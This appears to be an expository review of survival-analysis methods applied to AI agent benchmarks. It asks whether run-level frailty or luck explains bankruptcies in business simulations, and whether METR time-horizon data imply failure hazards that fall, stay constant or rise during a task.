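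When each run's own hazard rises like this, failure times can have a small spread even if the runs really do differ. For example, if every run has a Weibull hazard with k = 2 and half the runs are four times as fragile as the rest, the CV is only 0.64.

Some risks also affect every run at the same time. In E-Commerce Bench, no sales revenue reaches the merchant's account in the first two weeks, and 49 of the 90 runs had their lowest bank balance in January. The two GPT-5.5 bankruptcies on day 17 fall in this period, so they may reflect an early cash shortage that all runs face.

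EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which an agent manages the finances of a small lender for up to 132 months, has three scheduled economic crises. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) reports the share of runs that reach months 32, 59 and 112 and the end of the simulation, which gives a coarse survival curve. If that curve dropped after a crisis and then stayed fairly flat, the pattern would mostly reflect when the crises were scheduled.

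### Final money is weaker evidence

Most of these benchmarks rank agents by money, but the spread in final money is even weaker evidence about frailty than the spread in lifetimes, because gains compound. GPT-5.6 Sol's average result in E-Commerce Bench was a 14-fold increase in a year, or about 0.73% a day. A run that grew 0.1 percentage points faster each day would end the year with 44% more money.

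Luck also creates lasting differences in balance between runs that trade equally well. Suppose one run gets a good price on its first large order and is 20% richer than another at the end of January. If both grow at the same rate for the rest of the year, the first is still 20% richer in December, and the gap in yuan is larger because both businesses have grown.

Measuring runs by money can also hide failures, because a vending agent that stops trading loses only $2 a day. The Sonnet run that sold nothing ended with about $100 more than the average Claude 3.5 Haiku run, although the Haiku runs did sell a few items.

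### Averages over a shrinking set of runs

Pooling runs can make agents appear to slow down when some runs have ended. In Backlund and Petersson's charts, the average number of tool calls per day falls as the simulation goes on. For Sonnet and o3-mini, they attribute the decline mostly to the falling number of runs still going.

The message cap probably makes the effect stronger, since a run that sends 20 messages a day reaches it on day 100, while one that sends nine a day reaches it on day 222. Late in the simulation, only the slow runs are left, so average activity per run drops even if no run has changed its pace. A pooled hazard can fall in the same way when the high-risk runs fail first. Some of the slowdown was real, though. Around day 150, o3-mini's idle stretches coincided with a fall in net worth.

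Averaging only over surviving runs can also make agents look better. Fan and colleagues plot average assets this way, and GPT-5.5's curve rises once its bankrupt runs drop out. They use a dashed line once fewer than five runs remain, to warn readers that the average now covers only survivors.

### Where could lasting differences come from?

Runs of the same agent can differ widely even when they share a random seed, the number that fixes a simulation's random draws, such as how many customers turn up. Chen and colleagues used the same seed for every run, and GLM 5.1 survived for anywhere from one day to 319. Yan and colleagues ran one seed three times, and Claude Sonnet 5's average losses were $318,000, $176,000 and $195,000. Using different seeds could add to the variation, since an unlucky seed could make the market harder throughout a run.

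Sugiura and colleagues included a roasting company run by a fixed set of rules rather than a language model. It earned $3,163 on average, with a standard deviation of $3,475, which was larger than that of all but one of the language models. Its rules were the same in every run, so the variation must come from the simulation's random draws or from the other five firms, which language models were running. Some of the variation that people attribute to an agent therefore comes from its environment. If the environment is more favorable in some runs than in others from start to finish, that difference would also count as frailty, even though the agent did not cause it.

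In Vending-Bench, another language model writes the suppliers' replies, so an agent that happens to get a clear and generous answer from its first supplier may have an easier year. Fan and colleagues criticise this design for its randomness. In their own simulation, fixed rules decide every price and acceptance, and the language model only puts the decision into words. Runs still differed widely, so improvised supplier replies cannot be the only cause.

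Even if the market is fixed, two runs of the same agent can diverge from the first message because the agent's own text is partly random. For repeated runs, Fan and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that any difference in outcome is due entirely to the agent's policy "rather than to chance".

A misread delivery is the best-documented trigger of failure, but it is a doubtful source of frailty. Every run has deliveries, and an agent might be equally likely to misread any of them. If the mistake ends the business within days, it is the failure itself, and we can't infer from it whether the run was already fragile. It would count as frailty if the agent recovered but kept a false belief about deliveries and stayed more likely to fail for weeks.

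There is better evidence of lasting differences in the choices that agents make once and then leave alone. Agents in E-Commerce Bench can ship goods at different speeds. In 72 of the 88 runs that sold anything, agents sent at least 98% of shipments at a single speed, so they settled on it early and kept it nearly all year. Yet for nine of the 18 models, the share of fast shipments differed by more than 30 percentage points between runs of the same model. Fast shipping doubles the freight bill and reduces returns by a quarter, so these differences affect costs, but nobody has shown that they affect the risk of bankruptcy.

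Supplier choice also varies between runs. About a quarter of the suppliers in that simulation are fraudulent, and for 15 of the 18 models, the share of spending that went to them had a standard deviation across runs larger than its mean. Agents often went back to suppliers that had cheated them. Of the 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for an item that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. In one case, the agent reordered defective goods before the returns came in, because the sales history looked clean. An agent that comes across a fraudulent supplier early in a run may keep losing money to it for months.

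Early decisions can also take months to cause a failure. In one Qwen3.5-Plus run, the agent opened four shops on the first day of the year and soon spent three fifths of its money on stock. Sales never caught up. The bank balance first went negative on 2 May, and the run ended in bankruptcy that month. Anyone who knew about the January purchases could have seen in February that this run was at higher risk than most.

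False notes could do the most lasting damage in CEO-Bench and CEO Arena, which clear the agent's conversation at the start of each simulated week and keep only the agent's own files. Yan and colleagues matched agents' notes to their later decisions. For instance, an agent built on Doubao wrote that it would match a competitor's price, and then cut its own price. They caution that agents do not always carry out their written plans, and their comparison does not test whether bad notes lead to bankruptcy.

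In other simulations, notes seem to matter little. In Vending-Bench, Sonnet wrote long daily summaries to its scratchpad and never retrieved them. In E-Commerce Bench, memory calls made up 2.1% of tool calls. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote no notes in its five runs, four of which went bankrupt, so false notes can't have caused those bankruptcies.

A run can fail without differing from the agent's other runs in any lasting way. On day 105 of one CEO Arena run, a company managed by Doubao had about $467,000 of its original $500,000. The agent then set its stock targets for two products to 10,000 units each. The next day the company spent $469,000 on stock and had $57 left, and by day 110 it was bankrupt. In another run, an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Pro raised its daily development and marketing budgets to a combined $138,000 on day 35 and was bankrupt on day 38. Yan and colleagues picked these cases as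 illustrations, so they do not show how common such mistakes are. But if any run of an agent can make a mistake like this on any day, all its runs share the same risk, and those that last longest may just have been lucky.

To distinguish bad luck from frailty, researchers would have to measure something early in each run and check whether it predicts later failure. Chen and colleagues came close by asking agents to forecast their cash four weeks ahead and comparing the errors over the first four weeks. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were much more accurate than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which all went bankrupt in every run. But this compares different models. If early forecast errors across fifty or a hundred runs of a single model also predicted which runs failed soonest, that would be direct evidence of run-level frailty.

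## Do AI agents' failure rates really fall as a task goes on?

The best-known evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they work comes from software tasks, not business simulations. In early 2026, two analysts concluded from METR's pass-or-fail results that the hazard falls as a task goes on. In November, Zhao proved that pass-or-fail results cannot support this conclusion, because falling, constant and rising hazards can all produce the same success curve.

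### How METR builds a success curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using a suite of 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Most of the rest are software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours.

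To rate a task, METR has skilled professionals attempt it against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If there is no usable time, an expert estimates one. Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marks every run as a pass or a fail. Kwa and colleagues fit this curve to each agent's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks that take a person time t. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which that rate is one half, and the slope β sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. This is the log-logistic survival curve. Setting p to 0.8 gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is

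t₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but the fit uses only the human times. A run that goes wrong at the start of an eight-hour task counts the same as one that goes wrong at the end.

### From a half-life to a falling hazard

Under Ord's 2025 constant-hazard model, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise. Ord also drew exponential curves over six of METR's charts and judged by eye that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable parameter instead of two, but asked for a formal test.

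A constant hazard fitted the human results less well. People completed about half of the tasks rated at an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they should have completed about 6% of the twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the chart might mix people of different abilities.

Ord added in a footnote that differences between tasks could similarly affect the agents' curves. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the curve for the whole suite averages exponential curves with different rates. The hazard then appears to fall even if it is constant within each task.

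Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The fitted shape κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton found this reassuring and wrote of the models, "in fact they get better over time". On this reading, a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while models keep a higher background rate of failure. Hamilton also cautioned that the data hardly separate a task's length from its difficulty.

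Twelve days later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant hazard and wrote that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on". Ord was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit from the Weibull would not have been enough, because the exponential is a special case of it and so can never fit better.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models attempted largely the same tasks. If the suite mixes easy and hard tasks, that mix will flatten every model's curve. Statistical significance rules out chance but not selection. Ord's 2026 post does not discuss the earlier footnote.

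### How far do the fits disagree?

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic curve. Each was the better fit for seven models. In a March research note, METR (2026) tested several curves on task families left out of the fit, and these two predicted the results there about equally well. The best predictor was a log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model.

The curves differ much more at very high and very low success rates. The three curves below all have a 50% horizon of two hours, and the last two are equally steep at that point.

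| Curve | 10% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6.6 hours | 39 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 15 hours | 18 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.83 | 28 hours | 23 minutes | 28 seconds |

In this example, the 99% horizons from the Weibull and log-logistic curves differ by a factor of almost five. Ord gives a factor of 20 for the curves fitted to METR's data. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible a priori, but concludes that nobody knows which model is right and that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

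More runs of the existing tasks would not settle this. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect agent could not score above 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### The curve never follows a run

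The points at one hour and two hours on a success curve come from different tasks, and METR never observes the same run at both. Hamilton and Ord, however, both treat the points on the curve as successive moments in a run.

Two features of the curve look odd if it is read as the history of a run, and a simpler explanation is that both come from the tasks METR happened to include. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates at about one minute, where the suite of single steps ends and the longer tasks begin. In a run, this would mean a burst of failures around the first minute. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. In a run, this would mean that agents hardly ever fail between those times.

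Tasks of similar length also differ greatly in difficulty, so task-level frailty is large. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all six runs on fewer than 2% of them.

Errors in the rated times lower κ, as frailty does, even if every minute of real work is equally risky. If a task labelled as one hour really takes four, the agent faces four times the risk of a true one-hour task. METR estimates that experts' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length 80% of the time.

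Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. In Claude Opus 4.6's results, METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. By the formula for t₈₀, these changes raise β from about 0.6 to above 0.9. Most of the gap between this model's β and 1 therefore depends on occasional failures on short tasks.

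Hamilton thought it "a bit weird" that κ showed little relation to how capable a model was. This would be less surprising if κ mostly measured how varied the tasks are, since better models face the same variety. It would also help explain why METR's fits predict best with a single shared slope. However, the same pattern could appear if every model's hazard really did fall similarly.

### One curve, many possible hazards

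Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, proposed a different explanation for METR's curve, in which the hardest part of a task decides the outcome. Suppose a task has n subtasks, each with a random difficulty, and the agent draws m random numbers from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. The highest of all m + n numbers is equally likely to be any one of them, so the probability of success is

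m / (m + n)

If the number of subtasks is proportional to human time, this is a log-logistic curve with β = 1, and its hazard falls throughout.

Yet the hazard within any one attempt is constant, because once the agent has drawn its highest number, every further subtask has the same chance of beating it. The pooled hazard falls because the agent's highest number varies from attempt to attempt, and attempts with a low number fail sooner. Mathematically, this is the gamma frailty model with a variance of 1.

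Hilton's prediction that slopes should be close to 1 was fairly accurate. The fitted slopes for 14 models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and the human slope was 0.56. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's fitting made all the slopes slightly too shallow. Ord replied that the constant hazard was "something of a null hypothesis" and that a better model would probably replace it.

Zhao's first result covers every slope up to 1. If β is at most 1, the log-logistic success curve is a mixture of constant hazards:

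1 / (1 + (t/h)^β) = the average of exp(−λt) over tasks

for some distribution of the hazard λ. A short argument shows why. The function 1/(1 + u) is the average of exp(−zu) when z has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Putting (t/h)^β in place of u turns METR's curve into an average of Weibull curves with shape β. When β is at most 1, each of those Weibull curves is itself a mixture of exponentials, and so the whole curve is one too. If β is above 1, the hazard of the curve rises at first, and no mixture of constant hazards can do that.

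A model's published 50% horizon, h, and 80% horizon, t₈₀, are enough to check which case applies. Since t₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β), β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which puts β between about 0.77 and 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β is slightly above 1, because its 80% horizon of 15 minutes is slightly more than a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

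Zhao estimated the slope, β, for models in two releases of METR's data. In the newer release, nine of the ten leading models have a β below 1, while in the older one, 15 of 32 models have a β above 1. GPT-5's β is 1.11 in the older release and 0.79 in the newer one. METR changed the tasks and replaced nearly all the runs between releases, and Zhao gives no margin of error for the slopes, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, a slope that changes this much between releases is a poor basis for inferring how GPT-5's risk changes during a task.

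Zhao's second result allows the hazard of each task to rise or fall. Suppose a task with human time t and frailty Z gives the agent a success probability of

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale, k is the Weibull shape for a single task, and Z varies between tasks in the same way at every length. Zhao proved that some distribution of Z reproduces a log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if k is at least β. Similarly, a Weibull curve with shape κ can come from any k that is at least κ.

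A success curve with β = 0.8 could therefore come from tasks whose hazards fall (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise (k = 2). In this model, differences between tasks can make the pooled curve flatter than the curves of individual tasks, but not steeper. So Hamilton's κ of 0.6 gives a lower limit for k but no upper limit.

To illustrate this, Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in frailty. A Weibull fit to the pooled results gave κ = 0.532, below Hamilton's range for leading models. Under Hamilton's reading, this value would mean that the simulated agents improved sharply during each task.

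The larger k is, the more the tasks of any one length have to differ. If k equals β, the success probabilities of tasks at the 50% horizon are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If k is larger than β, more of those tasks must have success probabilities near 0 or 1. The average is 50% in both cases, so the success curve cannot distinguish them, but repeated runs of the same task can.

Neither result shows that agents' hazards are constant or rising. The second also assumes that frailty has the same distribution in short and long tasks. Reading k as a description of the course of a run still requires the prefix assumption.

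### How different would the tasks have to be?

Constant hazards might be possible in theory, but they would require implausibly large differences between tasks. For a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, the 90th percentile of hazard across tasks would have to be about 50 times the 10th percentile.

This spread is large but not implausible for METR's suite. Errors in the experts' time estimates could alone account for much of it. If 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the truth in either direction, the two ends of that range are sixteenfold apart. The tasks also differ in real difficulty, and GPT-5's split between tasks it always solves and tasks it never solves suggests that these differences are large. A κ of 0.6 can therefore be explained without a falling hazard within each task, although a falling hazard may still contribute.

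The human value is harder to explain this way, because with κ = 0.37 the same ratio would have to be about 2,000. The human data mix different people as well as different tasks, and some people may have given up. METR does not use failed attempts when it rates a task, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. If some people quit early and others persist, the pooled hazard will fall steeply. But it is also quite possible that a person's own risk of failure really drops once they understand a task.

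Hamilton takes the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 as a sign that people correct their errors better than agents do. Ord also calls the gap important but does not treat a lower κ as better or worse overall. If people and agents had the same 50% horizon, people would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. However, each agent's curve comes from one agent, while the human curve pools many people. A fair comparison would need a separate curve for each person, with enough attempts to fit a slope.

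### A study that timed each run

Timed runs remove the need to compare different tasks. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung adapted the marshmallow test, a psychological experiment on delayed gratification, for the 20-step runs in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. At each step, an agent can take one marshmallow, which ends the run, or wait. If it waits until the end, it gets two.

The study covers 84,540 runs from eight mostly small models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, under 64 conditions. The conditions differed in the character the agent had to play, whether it could see other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

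The pooled hazard falls steeply. Agents took the marshmallow at the first step in 6.2% of runs and at some point in 17.6%. That implies an average of about 0.7% per step after the first, about a ninth of the first-step rate.

The curves for individual models look quite different from the pooled curve. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early spike. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral also had an early spike, followed by a second rise in the last few steps. The pool's low average hides this second rise.

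The odds of giving in at any step also depended on the character the agent played. Compared with agents playing an adult, the odds were 8.65 times as high for those playing a child and 5.6 times as high for those playing an elderly person. Without the characters, the early spike was smaller and the hazard was flatter. At least some of the pooled decline therefore probably occurred because runs in the most failure-prone conditions tended to end first.

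Bogdanov and colleagues allowed for these measured differences with a regression for the hazard hᵢ(t) of run i at step t:

ln(hᵢ(t) / (1 − hᵢ(t))) = αₜ + the effects of run i's model and conditions

The term αₜ lets the risk change freely from step to step, but the regression has no frailty term, so it assigns the same hazard to any two runs of one model under the same conditions. It therefore cannot show whether some of those runs were fragile from the start. If one run in 18 was bound to give in at once and all the others had a steady risk of 0.7% per step, the pooled curve would look much like the observed one.

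The researchers did notice a selection effect elsewhere in their data. Among agents that could see each other, the average share of peers that had given in sometimes fell over time. This was because agents that had seen many others give in were more likely to give in themselves, and then dropped out of the average.

An earlier study of conversations, *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), also reports that the risk of failure changes over turns. It links abrupt changes in the conversation to failure, and gradual changes of topic to longer survival. An abrupt change can raise the risk partway through a conversation, which a fixed frailty cannot do. But a change in the pooled risk alone does not show whether the risk changes within conversations or a fixed frailty differs between them.

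The late rise in Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral is more informative than the early fall. A mixture of constant hazards cannot produce a rising pooled hazard, so unless the rise is noise, the risk in at least some of these runs must have increased. The agents may have been responding to the approaching end rather than to anything like fatigue, since they knew which of the 20 minutes they had reached.

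## What do repeated runs of the same task reveal?

Running the same tasks several times can show whether an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task or completes half of them reliably and has almost no chance on the rest. A success curve cannot distinguish these cases. In Zhao's frailty model, repeated runs are enough to work out the shape k of the hazard. For most leading models in METR's data, the method gives a k above 1, which would mean that their hazard rises during a task, whereas Hamilton's fits had suggested that it falls. But the new result depends on assumptions that nobody can check with METR's data, and the method ignores differences between runs of the same task.

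### Agreement between runs

If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always completes half of the tasks and never the other half, two runs will both succeed half the time. One run per task gives a success rate of 50% in both cases.

Let p be the agent's success probability on a particular task. If the runs are independent, two of them both succeed with probability p². The average of p² over all tasks of the same length is called pass²:

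pass² = average of p² = (average of p)² + Var(p)

Pass² exceeds the square of the average success rate by the variance between tasks in p, the probability that a run succeeds. To estimate p² for one task, an analyst counts pairs of runs. If an agent passes six of eight runs, both runs passed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so the estimate is 0.54. Squaring the pass rate of 6/8 would give 0.56. Squaring overestimates p² on average because it counts chance variation in the pass rate as a real difference between tasks.

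METR's runs of the same task agree more often than task length alone would predict. Nguyen and Fithian grouped each AI's runs on each task into a set and found that every run had the same result in 83% of the sets. If the chance of success depended only on the AI and the task's length, this would happen in about 60% of sets, which is already high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given AI. Since extra runs of the same task add little information, Nguyen and Fithian give less weight to tasks with many runs. They do not examine how the hazard changes within a task.

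In one alternative fit, METR let success probabilities vary between tasks of the same length, but set the variance at only a tenth of its maximum. At the 50% horizon, this would raise pass² from 0.25 to 0.275. Success probabilities seem to vary much more than that between real tasks of the same length.

However, Princeton University researchers report that agents that can solve a task often don't solve it on every run. For every model, they found a substantial gap between the share of tasks solved at least once in several runs and the share solved in all of them. There would be no gap if an agent always solved or always failed each task.

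### Two runs are like one longer run

In Zhao's model, a task with human time t and frailty Z gives the success probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). The frailty belongs to the task, so two runs of it share the same Z, and the chance that both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

The last expression is the chance of completing a single run of a task that has the same frailty but is 2^(1/k) times as long. This is true for every value of Z, so it remains true after averaging over tasks. Writing m₂(t) for pass² at length t and S(t) for the success curve gives

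m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) t)

The result no longer depends on the distribution of frailty, which an analyst could not infer from the success curve alone. The analyst only needs to compare two curves, both of which can be estimated.

Under this formula, two runs of a task carry twice the risk of one. With a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task also doubles the risk, so two runs of a one-hour task are as risky as one run of a two-hour task. To double the risk of a single run, the task has to be only 1.41 times as long if the hazard rises over time (k = 2), but four times as long if it falls (k = 0.5).

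With METR's log-logistic curve, pass² at the 50% horizon is 1/(1 + 2^(β/k)). The three middle rows of the table below share one success curve, with β = 0.8.

| Tasks at the 50% horizon | Two runs both succeed | Six runs all agree |
|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 0.250 | 3% |
| k = 0.8 (falling hazard) | 0.333 | 29% |
| k = 1 (constant hazard) | 0.365 | 41% |
| k = 2 (rising hazard) | 0.431 | 69% |
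| Each always or never solved | 0.500 | 100% |

For GPT-5 in the older release of METR's data, Zhao estimates a slope β of 1.11 and a k of 3.7. These values imply a pass² of about 0.45 at the 50% horizon, close to the maximum of 0.5.

Telling a rising hazard from a falling one does not require the Weibull form. Zhao proves that if the average hazard since the start of a task never increases, one run of a longer task can be as risky as two runs of a shorter one only if the longer task is at least twice as long. So if the pass² curve is less than one doubling of task length from the success curve, the hazard cannot be constant or falling throughout, though it may still fall during part of the task.

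### Zhao's results for METR's models

Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's data. The older one has 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and the newer one has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. They share 155 tasks but only 1,707 runs. METR (2026) also moved to new evaluation infrastructure for the newer release.

For each model, Zhao fits METR's curve to the pass rates, then keeps the slope fixed and slides the curve towards shorter tasks until it fits the results for pairs of runs. The size of this shift, measured in doublings of task length, is the estimate of 1/k. To find the margin of error, Zhao repeats the calculation on 1,000 resampled sets of task families, which are groups of similar tasks. In simulations with a known k, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 88% and 95% of the time.

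Zhao counts a model as leading if its 50% horizon is at least 100 minutes. The table shows how many leading models have an interval entirely above k = 1.

| Runs and tasks in the analysis | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All tasks given equal weight | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
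| Only tasks timed by humans | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | too few tasks | 0 of 6 |

When Zhao uses all pairs of runs, the median k for leading models is about 2.6 in the older release and 1.9 in the newer one. The intervals are wide. GPT-5's k is 3.7 in the older release (interval 2.1 to 8.5) and 2.2 in the newer one (1.3 to 3.8). GPT-5.2's interval is only just above 1, starting at 1.01.

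In the analyses that Zhao treats as evidence, which include hundreds of combinations of model and method, no model's interval lies entirely below k = 1. So repeated runs provide no sign of a falling hazard, but they do not rule one out for every model, since many of the intervals span 1.

The drop from 9 of 10 to 3 of 5 exaggerates the change, because only five leading models in the newer release had enough tasks with runs in different batches. Four of these five had intervals entirely above 1 when Zhao used all pairs, and only Claude Opus 4.6 changed. Its estimated k hardly moved, from 1.9 to 1.8, but its interval widened enough to include 1.

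The result for human-timed tasks is a more serious problem. Nguyen and Fithian report that an expert set the time for 29% of the tasks in the newer release, because METR had no valid human timing for them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that expert-set times are more common among long tasks. Keeping only the human-timed tasks therefore removes many of the tasks that are hard for leading models, which probably widens the intervals.

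But the estimates also vary with the type of task. Across all the models in the newer release, not only the leading ones, the median k is 1.5 for the full set of tasks, 1.3 for human-timed tasks and 1.02 for tasks with estimated times, though the last figure covers fewer models. Since both subsets give a lower value than the full set, some of the full-set result may come from mixing two kinds of tasks in proportions that change with task length. Zhao names this and measurement error as possible explanations but could not establish either.

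Reading k as the shape of a hazard requires assuming that runs are independent, that the success curve is log-logistic, that difficulty has the same distribution at every task length, and that the prefix assumption holds. If all four hold, the older release is evidence that the average hazard was neither constant nor falling for its five leading models. The success curve already suggested this for o3 and GPT-5, whose β in that release is above 1. The newer release is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

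Without the prefix assumption, a k above 1 means only that a task's total risk grows faster than the time a person needs to complete it. With k = 2, a task that takes a person twice as long carries four times the risk. The extra risk might build up as the agent's errors compound, or the longer task might be harder from the start.

Both releases predate METR's latest data, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that should take people far longer. Longer tasks would narrow the intervals for leading models, but if their times are estimated, the doubt about human-timed tasks would remain.

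### Other analyses of the same runs

An anonymous paper under review for the machine learning conference ICLR 2027 reaches a similar conclusion in its title, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*. This paragraph relies on Zhao's account of the paper. The paper also uses METR's repeated runs, but it estimates the distribution of task frailty directly instead of sliding a curve, and it doesn't assume a family such as the gamma. The corrected Weibull shape parameters are above 1.

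This supports Zhao's calculation, but it is not independent evidence, because both analyses use METR's data. When Zhao tested the estimator on artificial data with a known k, its estimates were too high on average and its intervals missed the true value in two of four trials.

Zhao also reports that Agustín Merlet Echavarría looked at four runs instead of two. Averaged over models, the 50% horizon for four successes in a row was 2.33 times shorter than the single-run horizon in the older release and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one. By this measure, an agent with a two-hour single-run horizon would have a horizon of about 50 minutes for four successes in a row.

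Merlet Echavarría presents this as a gap in reliability and draws no conclusions about the hazard. But the derivation for two runs also works for r runs, where the horizon shrinks by a factor of r^(1/k). A constant hazard (k = 1) would therefore make the four-run horizon four times shorter. Factors of 2.33 and 2.39 correspond to a k of about 1.6, close to Zhao's median of 1.5 for all models in the newer release.

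Comparing pairs of runs with triples also tests the statistical model, because both should give the same k. Zhao found a significant difference for 5 of 20 AI models in the newer release and 3 of 31 in the older one, where chance alone would produce one or two in each. The statistical model therefore fits some agents poorly. Among the leading AI models, only one of the ten in the newer release and none of the five in the older one showed a significant difference.

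### Runs that fail together

The method attributes agreement between runs to differences between tasks. If a server fault makes several runs of a task fail together, the task looks harder than it is and the estimate of k is too high. In one of Zhao's examples, a correlation of just 0.1 between runs raises the estimate to 2.7 when the true k is 2.

This is why Zhao also paired runs from different batches. Two runs are in the same batch if they start within an hour of each other, or if they are connected by a chain of runs that each start within an hour of the next. A brief fault should affect only one batch, so it cannot make runs from different batches agree.

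The correlation would have to be fairly strong to bring a leading model's estimate down to k = 1: at least 0.26 in the newer release and 0.57 in the older one. In the newer release, Zhao compares agreement within and between batches and estimates the extra correlation for leading models at −0.11, with an upper limit of 0.07. In the older release, the same test gives an interval from −0.43 to 0.82, which is too wide to tell us much. The evidence there comes from the pairs from different batches, which give estimates of k above 1 for all five leading models.

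Even with pairing across batches, the remaining runs would give a distorted picture if METR was more likely to rerun a task after particular results, or reran hard tasks more often when they were long. Zhao cannot test for this using the results alone.

Dropping tasks that every model solves or no model solves would bias the estimate of k, since those tasks supply much of the agreement between runs. An analyst might drop them because they do not help to rank models. In Zhao's simulations, dropping them raised the estimate of 1/k by 0.15 to 0.32, enough to make a true k of 2 look like 1.2 to 1.5.

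### Errors in human times

METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and experts' estimates are even less accurate. These random errors usually make the estimate of k too low because they spread the recorded lengths over a wider range than the true ones. A true doubling of length then looks like more than a doubling, and the distance between the two curves grows.

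Zhao tried to correct for errors in the recorded times, using METR's own estimate of those errors. Zhao added artificial errors of increasing size to the times, tracked how 1/k changed, and extrapolated back to the value 1/k would have with no errors. The correction raised the median k for leading models from 1.9 to 2.3 in the newer release and from 2.6 to 2.9 in the older one.

The correction may be too large. If an expert gives a group of similar tasks the same rounded time and the true times scatter around it, the errors do not bias k. The technique would still raise k, and Zhao shows that its output does not show which kind of error is present.

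Systematic errors in the recorded times affect k only if they change with task length. If every time is too long by the same factor, the horizon moves but k stays the same, because k depends on ratios of lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3.

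Error in the recorded task times could make k too high if it grows with task length. METR's measured times come only from successful attempts, and the people who succeed at a hard task may be faster than those who fail. ErnestScribbler also worried that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, but had no data to test this. If such effects shortened the recorded times of long tasks most, so that tasks that differ sixteenfold in length appeared to differ only eightfold, a constant hazard would look like k = 1.33.

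### Longer tasks may be harder from the start

Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but a task twice as long has twice the hazard per minute from the start. Doubling the length then quadruples the total risk, and the method returns k = 2 even though no run becomes riskier as it proceeds.

According to Zhao, the anonymous ICLR submission gives a general formula in which results from different tasks measure k + c instead of k if difficulty is proportional to task length raised to the power c. The median of 1.9 for leading models in the newer release is therefore compatible with a constant hazard (k = 1) and c = 0.9. In that case, a task twice as long would be about 1.9 times as risky per minute. This seems quite possible for software, where a ten-hour project often begins with more files and longer instructions than a ten-minute fix.

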